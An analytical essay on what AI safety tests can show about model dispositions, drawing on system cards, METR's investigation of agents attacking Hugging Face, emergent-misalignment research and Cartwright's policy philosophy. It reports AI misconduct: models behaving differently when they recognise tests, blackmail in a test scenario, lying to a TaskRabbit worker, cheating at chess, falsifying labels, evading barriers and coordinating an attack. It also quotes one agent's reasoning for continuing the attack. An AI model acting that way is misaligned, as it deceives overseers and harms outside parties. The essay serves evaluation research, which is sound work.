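When the system prompt identified the model as one of the fictional models, it added the sign to 99.7 per cent of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and to 14.8 per cent of its answers in real conversations. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate was 5.0 per cent, but it rose to 94.3 per cent when the prompt also described the interaction as an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the sign from earlier activations, using ten probes and two other kinds of method. None worked reliably, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues such as exam questions.

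The label may miss some cases of recognition, since before this training the Qwen model mentioned in 14 per cent of its answers that HarmBench seemed to be an evaluation. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a probe's output as a fact about what a model has recognised.

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes are too coarse to distinguish, for example, believing something from merely accepting it for practical purposes. They conclude that researchers also need to see how behaviour varies across contexts. A probe that separates exam questions from casual conversation might likewise be detecting the format of the question rather than the model's recognition that it is being tested.

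### Training after a test

A test can also lead the developer to change the model. Suppose a test in June shows that a model cheats when a problem is too hard. The developer trains it not to, and in August it passes. This resembles a fink, because the test revealed a disposition and also led the developer to remove it.

A fink acts when the stimulus condition arises, as the electro-fink does when something touches the wire, so the later training wasn't strictly a fink. The model cheated in the June test, its parameters stayed the same throughout, and training changed them afterwards. The model had the disposition in June and may have lacked it in August, which is an ordinary change over time. A product that switched to a more cautious model whenever a dangerous request arrived would be closer to a fink.

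After such training, the model may have lost its tendency to cheat, or it may have learned only to avoid cheating in situations like the ones in the test. The tester can compare the old and new versions on problems written after the training. The change extends beyond the original test if the new version cheats less on these problems too, but not if it improves only on the old ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its pre-release tests of that model, includes results of both kinds. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on difficult cybersecurity problems. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest problems of this kind and added a forbidden shortcut to the answer. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra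 never did.

OpenAI penalised cheating on other tasks during Astra's training, but it says it built no training tasks to match this test. If so, the result is some evidence that the effect of the penalties carried over to new tasks. In another test, which OpenAI wrote after Astra's training had ended, the models met barriers such as "access denied" messages. Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Astra's tendency to do this seems weaker, but it hasn't gone. Because Astra and Sol are different models, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from penalising cheating.

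### Bad behaviour that a scenario produces

*Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Nim seemed to sign appropriately in conversation. When the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed the recordings, he found that Nim's trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's signing was a mimic, because it looked like language but came from the trainers' prompts.

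Summerfield and colleagues suspect that some tests of AI systems make the same mistake. In one, a model acting as a company's assistant learned from an email that an employee was having an affair, and used this to blackmail him. The researchers who ran the test admit in their supplementary materials that the scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the model can produce blackmail, but think the test reveals little about how likely it is to do so elsewhere.

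They also criticise the use of anecdotes. In a well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. In another case, researchers reported that models could deliberately do badly on tests, but the researchers had instructed or trained them to, so the result might show only that models follow instructions.

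Testers can check whether a behaviour is a mimic by keeping the conflict between goals and changing the story. Summerfield and colleagues imagine telling a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. If the model wavers between desserts much as it does between finishing a task and shutting down, the shutdown test may show only that conflicting instructions produce inconsistent behaviour. Testers can also reduce the pressure or give the model an honest way to reach its goal. If the bad behaviour persists through many such changes, role-play becomes a less convincing explanation.

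Whether the blackmail is a mimic depends on which disposition someone claims to have found. Acting out a story could mimic a disposition to secretly pursue goals of the model's own. But if the claim is only that the model writes blackmail when the circumstances resemble such a story, the test shows a real disposition, and the employee in a real case would suffer whatever the cause. Not all the findings rest on anecdotes. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 often cheated at chess against a strong program, since it tried to rewrite the board position in 74 per cent of games.

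Another possible cause is a tendency to give researchers what they seem to expect. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained to be more sycophantic (eager to please) also appeared to get better at detecting signs of a test. Steering OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b with patterns linked to sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with patterns linked to scheming. These experiments measured awareness, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

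Mimics also occur in tests of ability. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that a test may not measure what it seems to if a model solves the task in a way the tester didn't intend. A model that finds the answer in a file left on the computer hasn't shown that it can solve the problem, whether or not it broke a rule.

Recognising a test can even cause bad behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in a simulation of a hard cybersecurity test in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked simulated targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that they are, the test is much weaker evidence about real attacks.

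Even then, the behaviour could still cause harm, because a model can mistake a real system for a simulation. The institute notes that in real incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their task. It is running further experiments to find out how much this belief affects Astra's behaviour.

### When awareness explains a result

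People can explain away almost any result by saying that the model knew it was being tested. Those who distrust the model can say this whenever it behaves well, and those who trust it can say this whenever it behaves badly in a simulation. Without a separate measure of the model's awareness, neither view can be tested.

If a model remarks in its reasoning that it is being tested, the remark can serve as a separate but imperfect measure of its awareness, as the compass did for the magnet. If awareness explains the model's good behaviour, changing that awareness should also change the behaviour by about the expected amount. For example, recognition of the test in 5 per cent of runs can't by itself explain good behaviour in the other 95 per cent.

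OpenAI compared Astra with Sol in this way. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to its models and had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn, with another model simulating the software tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a fall of 53 per cent. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol, so awareness might have explained the improvement.

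OpenAI therefore looked only at cases in which neither model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags, so stated awareness of being tested can't explain most of the improvement. Unstated awareness might still explain it, and the experiments by Donnelly and colleagues suggest that no current method could reliably rule this out.

The problem also appears in Anthropic's models. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than the company's earlier models. It says that its more capable Mythos 5 has significant awareness of tests and doesn't always put that awareness into words. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's assessment underestimated that model's awareness of tests, but adds that this doesn't show the model is unsafe.

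Apollo was similarly cautious, concluding that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of Astra were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned. It cited the short time it had for testing and Astra's awareness of being tested. Across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 per cent of 100 runs for Sol. Apollo couldn't check how much of this difference was due to awareness, because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

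## From tested to untested contexts

Suppose a model doesn't recognise the tests, the scenarios are realistic and nobody retrains the model afterwards. In 1,000 trials it refuses every harmful request. The developer now wants to sell it to a chain of pharmacies, where customers will ask it about medicines, sometimes in languages that the tests left out. To show that it will refuse harmful requests there too, the developer could argue as follows:

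1. The model refused every harmful request in the tests.
2. The best explanation is that it has a stable disposition to refuse harmful requests.
3. It will still have this disposition in the pharmacies.
4. Nothing in the pharmacies will block the disposition, or combine with it to produce something other than a refusal.
5. So the model will refuse harmful requests in the pharmacies.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the trials directly support only the statement about the tests. The rest of the argument is about what caused the refusals and whether the same causes will operate elsewhere.

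### What 1,000 trials can establish

The developer can predict something without mentioning dispositions at all. Suppose the model fails to refuse a fixed share p of harmful requests, and the testers draw requests at random. The probability of n refusals in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.3 per cent, the probability of 1,000 refusals in a row is about 5 per cent, and a higher failure rate makes it lower still. So a statistician would say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3 per cent. (For any long run of n trials without a failure, 3/n is a good approximation to this bound.)

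If the pharmacies receive 100,000 harmful requests a year, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would still mean 300 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers wrote only 50 requests and worded each in 20 ways. If the model always treats different wordings of a request alike, they have in effect run 50 trials, and the bound rises to about 5.8 per cent.

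Above all, the bound applies only to requests drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose the tests were all in English, but 2 per cent of harmful requests in the pharmacies are in Welsh and the model complies with half of those. Its failure rate in the pharmacies is then at least 1 per cent, more than three times the bound, even though the bound was calculated correctly. If the testers had instead drawn 1,000 harmful requests at random from the pharmacies, about 20 would have been in Welsh, and the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 1 in 20,000.

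A random sample of real use is therefore very good evidence when testers can get one. But the bound applies to an average, so a model can meet it and still get a rare kind of request wrong every time. If one request in 10,000 is in a certain language, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of including none. Testers also can't sample customers' requests before a product goes on sale, so the developer needs a reason to think that those requests will resemble the tested ones in the respects that matter.

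### Smaller classes in Tennessee and California

Governments have the same problem when they copy a policy that worked elsewhere. In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, Cartwright (2012) distinguishes three claims that people often confuse: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A randomised controlled trial, which uses chance to decide who receives a treatment, is a good way to establish that the treatment worked for the people in the trial. But Joyce and Cartwright point out in *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice* that teachers and officials need to predict whether it will work where they are, and the trial alone gives them little basis for doing so.

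The best-known example is class size. A good trial in Tennessee found that smaller classes improved several educational outcomes. California passed a law in spring 1996 to reduce class sizes, and schools across the state had done so by that autumn. The results were generally no better than before, and sometimes worse.

In *Will Your Policy Work?*, Cartwright attributes the failure mainly to a shortage of good teachers and space. Tennessee had enough of both. California had about 65,700 classes before the change and needed 18,400 more, an increase of 28 per cent. Schools hired many poorly qualified teachers, and many of the least qualified ended up in the most disadvantaged schools. Some classes met in unsuitable places, and others took space from activities that had also been helping children learn.

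Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie's *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) calls good teachers and adequate rooms "support factors", things that must be in place for the policy to have its effect. Cartwright compares them to the ingredients of a pancake, where leaving out the eggs ruins the result instead of making it a quarter smaller.

She also puts the point in a formula. Slightly simplified, the outcome Y in a particular school is

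Y = a + bX + W,

where X is the policy, a is the starting level and W is the contribution of other causes. It is tempting to read b as the fixed strength of the policy. But Cartwright says that b represents the support factors, which differ from school to school, and that a trial reveals only their average effect among the schools it covered.

Suppose smaller classes raise test scores by 8 points in schools with good teachers and enough space, and do nothing in other schools. If 90 per cent of the schools in a trial have both, the average gain is 7.2 points. In another state where only 25 per cent have both, the same policy raises scores by an average of 2 points. The trial measured the effect correctly, and smaller classes help in the same way in both states, but the trial's result is more than three times the average gain in the second state.

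California's case was worse, because the policy itself used up the support factors. Thompson (2009), in *How to tell when efficacy will NOT translate into effectiveness*, argues that putting a policy into practice can be self-defeating. The state caused its shortage of teachers by reducing class sizes, much as striking the glass in Lewis's example causes the sorcerer to act. The same could happen with an AI system. Suppose a company tests a coding model with ten engineers, who read everything it writes and catch its mistakes. If the company then gives the model to every department, it may produce far more code than the engineers can read. The model's dispositions would be the same, but careful review was a support factor for the good results in the test.

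Cartwright objects that the common advice to look for evidence from places like your own doesn't specify which similarities count. The US Department of Education, for example, recommended programmes that had succeeded in trials in at least two typical settings, including schools "similar to yours". Cartwright also cites a housing experiment whose researchers limited their results to families like those in the study, who lived in high-rise public housing in the mid-1990s, had some interest in moving and were organised enough to apply. The list seems to include whatever the researchers could think of, and she asks why it omits where the cities were. Similarity also changes over time. CfEY's *Causation in Evidence-Based Policymaking and Education* (2021), which uses the California case to explain Cartwright and Hardie's methods, warns that many findings from before the pandemic depended on conditions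 that may no longer hold.

Cartwright concludes that California needed a causal model of its own programme, not another experiment. She is right that nobody needed a trial to foresee the shortage of teachers, since it follows from the number of new classes. But she built her model after the programme had failed, and in it she hypothesises that smaller classes, good teachers and good rooms are all necessary together. To test that, researchers would have to compare schools with and without each support factor. Testers of AI systems can often make such comparisons easily. For the pharmacies, they could vary the language, the length of the conversation and whether the customer claims to be a doctor, and see which changes affect the refusals.

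### Several dispositions behind one record

The 1,000 refusals might come from a disposition to refuse harmful requests, requests that contain alarming words, or requests written in the blunt style that testers tend to use. Any of these three dispositions would produce a perfect record if every test request was harmful, alarmingly worded and blunt. Only the first would also produce a refusal when a customer politely asks how many tablets it would take to make someone sleep and not wake up.

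A real case from July 2026 raises the same difficulty on a much larger scale. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit known software weaknesses. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they learned.

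Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They had found another way to produce the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for it. In fact, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

The evidence comes from the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or in records of other attempts, 66 in gaining infrastructure or credentials more generally, and 21 in helping other agents. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. These figures are rough because another AI system did the classifying, METR didn't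 have time to check it carefully, and the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart.

The same record is compatible with quite different dispositions. The agents may tend to look for ways round a test they can't pass honestly, to attack any system within reach, or to join in with whatever other agents are doing. These hypotheses lead us to expect different behaviour elsewhere, though METR doesn't derive predictions from them.

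| New situation | Agents try to get round a test they can't pass | Agents attack whatever they can reach | Agents join in with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is possible | Little reason to attack | They attack | They attack if others do |
| The task is impossible, but the agents know how the scoring works | They submit an improper answer and have little reason to attack | They attack | They attack if others do |
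| The task is impossible, and each agent is alone | They look for a way to cheat, which may include an attack | They attack | They don't attack |
| A customer's job that nobody scores | Little reason to attack, unless the customer's approval works like a score | They attack | They attack if others do |

Some details of the incident count against a general disposition to attack. One of the main coordinating agents had hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its own task. After other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. The agents' broad interest in credentials, however, is evidence for such a disposition. The obvious next step would be to test the agents in the situations in the table, but METR had no access to the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent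 of the attackers.

Our estimate of the agents' tendency to attack also depends on which agents we count. Among the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 700 attackers were only a few per cent of the total. A company could not use either figure to work out how likely such an agent is to attack someone while doing the company's accounts.

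METR's investigation didn't cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants future investigations to examine all three, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The last is a question about dispositions, which no reconstruction of events can answer by itself.

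Even the narrowest hypothesis, that a model would attack someone only to learn about its scoring, is not very reassuring. Developers score their models constantly, in training as well as in tests, so such a model would have many occasions to attack. The remedy depends on which hypothesis is true. Removing impossible tasks should help if agents are trying to get round a test, while keeping agents apart should help if they are following each other.

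### Scruples that win and scruples that lose

The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this very rarely stopped them. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If a tester had asked these models beforehand whether such an attack was acceptable, they might have said no, and the tester might have wrongly concluded that they wouldn't carry one out.

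Aid agencies have made a similar mistake with people. Cartwright describes a nutrition project in Bangladesh modelled on a successful one in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The project taught mothers and other carers how to feed children better, and they learned more than carers elsewhere. Yet according to an assessment by Save the Children, malnutrition after six years was as common in the project's areas as outside them.

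The agents' scruples did make a difference in at least one case. An agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and first asked the other agents whether they agreed. One objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent seems to have dropped the idea. Both were apparently part of the group that was breaking into Hugging Face.

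So the agents seem to have had some disposition to avoid unethical acts, which prevailed over their other aims in the case of the email but not the attack. The argument about the pharmacies faces the same problem. Suppose the model reliably refuses to give lethal doses and also reliably helps medical professionals. When a customer who claims to be a nurse asks for a lethal dose, both dispositions are relevant, and the developer can't learn from separate tests which will prevail. Unless testers have a rule for how scruples and helpfulness combine, they have to test the two together.

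### Training that changes more than its target

Cartwright argues that a causal principle carries over to a new setting only if the structure that produces it is also present there. She remarks that three toasters on sale in Oxford presumably differ inside, even though people made them to do the same job. Without some theory of what keeps a principle stable, she thinks, induction is "entirely hit or miss".

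Two versions of a language model may likewise have the same score but differ internally. Customers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. If fine-tuning on a narrow task affects only that task, the developer's earlier results still apply to everything else.

Jan Betley and colleagues report an exception in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, they classed about 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

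In a control experiment, the examples contained the same flawed code, but the user requested it for a computer security class. This training didn't have the same broad effect, so the flaws in the code alone can't explain the result. The effect seems to have depended on the assistant harming an unsuspecting user.

For cases like this, Cartwright and Hardie recommend a "vertical search", which looks for the level of abstraction at which a cause operates. At the lowest level, both sets of examples teach the model to write insecure code, but at a more abstract level only one set teaches it to harm people who trust it, and that lesson applies to medical advice as well as to code. The developer of the pharmacy model therefore can't judge from its subject alone whether a customer's fine-tuning is harmless.

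Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain trigger. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions mainly when the trigger was present. A tester who didn't know the trigger could have run thousands of ordinary trials and seen almost nothing wrong.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, later found something similar with the kind of training that developers use. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began attempting sabotage and cooperating with malicious users. Safety training with prompts like ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversational tests, but it still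 misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Testers who had relied on conversations to predict its behaviour as an agent would have been wrong, however many conversations they had run.

These results don't show that every disposition is fragile. Learning to cheat led to much less misbehaviour of other kinds when the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could largely undo the misalignment, so good behaviour can also spread from a narrow set of examples. But anyone who relies on a test of the original model needs to know whether it has been trained since, even on an apparently unrelated task.

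### Do traits hold across contexts?

A model's parameters stay the same unless someone changes them, so its behaviour should have some stable explanation. But that explanation may not be a familiar trait such as caution or honesty. In the Google study of everyday dilemmas, models that rated themselves as unimpulsive often gave impulsive advice, so a trait measured by questionnaire didn't carry over even to conversations on the same subject.

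Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examined a similar inference in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). Researchers often compare a model's answers with surveys from different countries to see whose values it shares. Khan and colleagues found that the results varied greatly with the format of the questions, and that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues poorly predicted its agreement on others. On this evidence, "this model has American values" may describe only its answers to one questionnaire.

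Researchers who look inside a model also have to extrapolate from the examples they used. Friedman and Duede describe a classifier that seemed to detect from a model's activations whether the model represented a sentence as true. Its developers had trained it on affirmative sentences, and it failed when other researchers tried it on sentences containing "not", so it wasn't detecting truth in general.

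Friedman and Duede separate belief from mere acceptance by changing the stakes but not the evidence, since belief should stay the same while acceptance may change. Testers could use the same approach with the pharmacy model. If it refuses because a request is harmful, gentler wording shouldn't change its answer, but making the request harmless should. Testers could learn more about why it refuses from a dozen pairs of requests like these than from another 1,000 blunt requests.

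### Situations too dangerous to test

Some of the most important contexts should not be tested directly, such as a real opportunity to release a dangerous chemical. Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying the relevant features in harmless tasks with the same structure, then extrapolating to the dangerous ones. They note that engineers estimate a material's strength without pushing it to catastrophic failure.

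The comparison is helpful, but engineers know a good deal about how materials behave under stress. Suppose testers find that a model breaks a harmless rule in 1 per cent of runs at the lowest level of pressure, 2 per cent at the next and 4 per cent at the third. If the rate keeps doubling, it will be 64 per cent at the seventh level. If instead the increase between levels keeps growing by one percentage point, as it did from 1 to 2, the rate at the seventh level will be 22 per cent. Both curves fit the three results perfectly, and more trials at the same levels wouldn't help to choose between them.

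The curves predict 8 and 7 per cent at a fourth level of pressure, so results there would help to choose between them, but distinguishing such close figures would take thousands of trials. The testers would also need evidence that the harmless and dangerous tasks share the features that matter. Voudouris and colleagues regard finding such features as the main scientific challenge. If a model breaks trivial rules because it can tell that they are trivial, its behaviour in harmless tasks may be a poor guide to its behaviour in dangerous ones at any level of pressure.

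### Would a good generalisation do as well?

A Humean can accept nearly all of this without believing that dispositions are anything more than patterns. Suppose testers find that the pharmacy model refuses harmful requests in every language they try, in long and short conversations, and whether or not the customer claims to be a nurse. The generalisation that the model refuses harmful requests in all these contexts supports the same prediction for the pharmacies as the claim that the model is disposed to refuse them. If the refusals depend on a support factor, the Humean can include that factor in the generalisation.

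Cartwright concedes much of this. In *Causal laws, policy predictions, and the need for genuine powers* (2007), she argues that even knowledge of causal laws has no special value in predicting what a policy or a new technology will do. Such predictions depend on a relationship being invariant, meaning that it stays the same when someone makes the proposed change, and any invariant relationship would be equally useful.

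Cartwright then asks how anyone can know in advance that a relationship will be invariant. She thinks capacities and nomological machines help answer this question because they typically have visible markers, such as a body's charge. People can learn to use these markers to recognise when the causal laws that a capacity or machine supports will hold. But she also says that well-established empirical laws often connect a capacity with its marker. A Humean can rely on those laws without appealing to the capacity.

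Both sides have fewer markers to work with in AI systems. But Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that strongly affected emergent misalignment and helped to predict which models would show it. They linked the pattern to a "toxic persona". If it proves reliable in other models, testers could look for it before a model misbehaves. A dispositional theorist would call the pattern part of the causal basis of the misbehaviour and a Humean would call it one half of a useful regularity, but both would use it in the same way.

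In practice, the idea of a disposition mostly adds a set of questions. Someone who reads "100 per cent refused" may ask only whether the sample was large enough, but asking what the model is disposed to do means considering what triggers a refusal, what could prevent one, and what other tendencies might be at work in the same conversation. Those questions lead to tests in Welsh, with gentler wording and with customers who claim to be nurses. A Humean who wants a generalisation that will hold in the pharmacies has just as much reason to run these tests.

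The two views could still encourage different habits when a test gives an unwelcome result. If the model tells one customer a lethal dose, someone who believes it is disposed to refuse may be tempted to keep that claim and say that something masked the disposition. A Humean may be tempted to add "except in this case" to the generalisation. Neither response helps the next customer unless the testers find out what was different about that conversation, by changing one feature at a time until the model refuses again.
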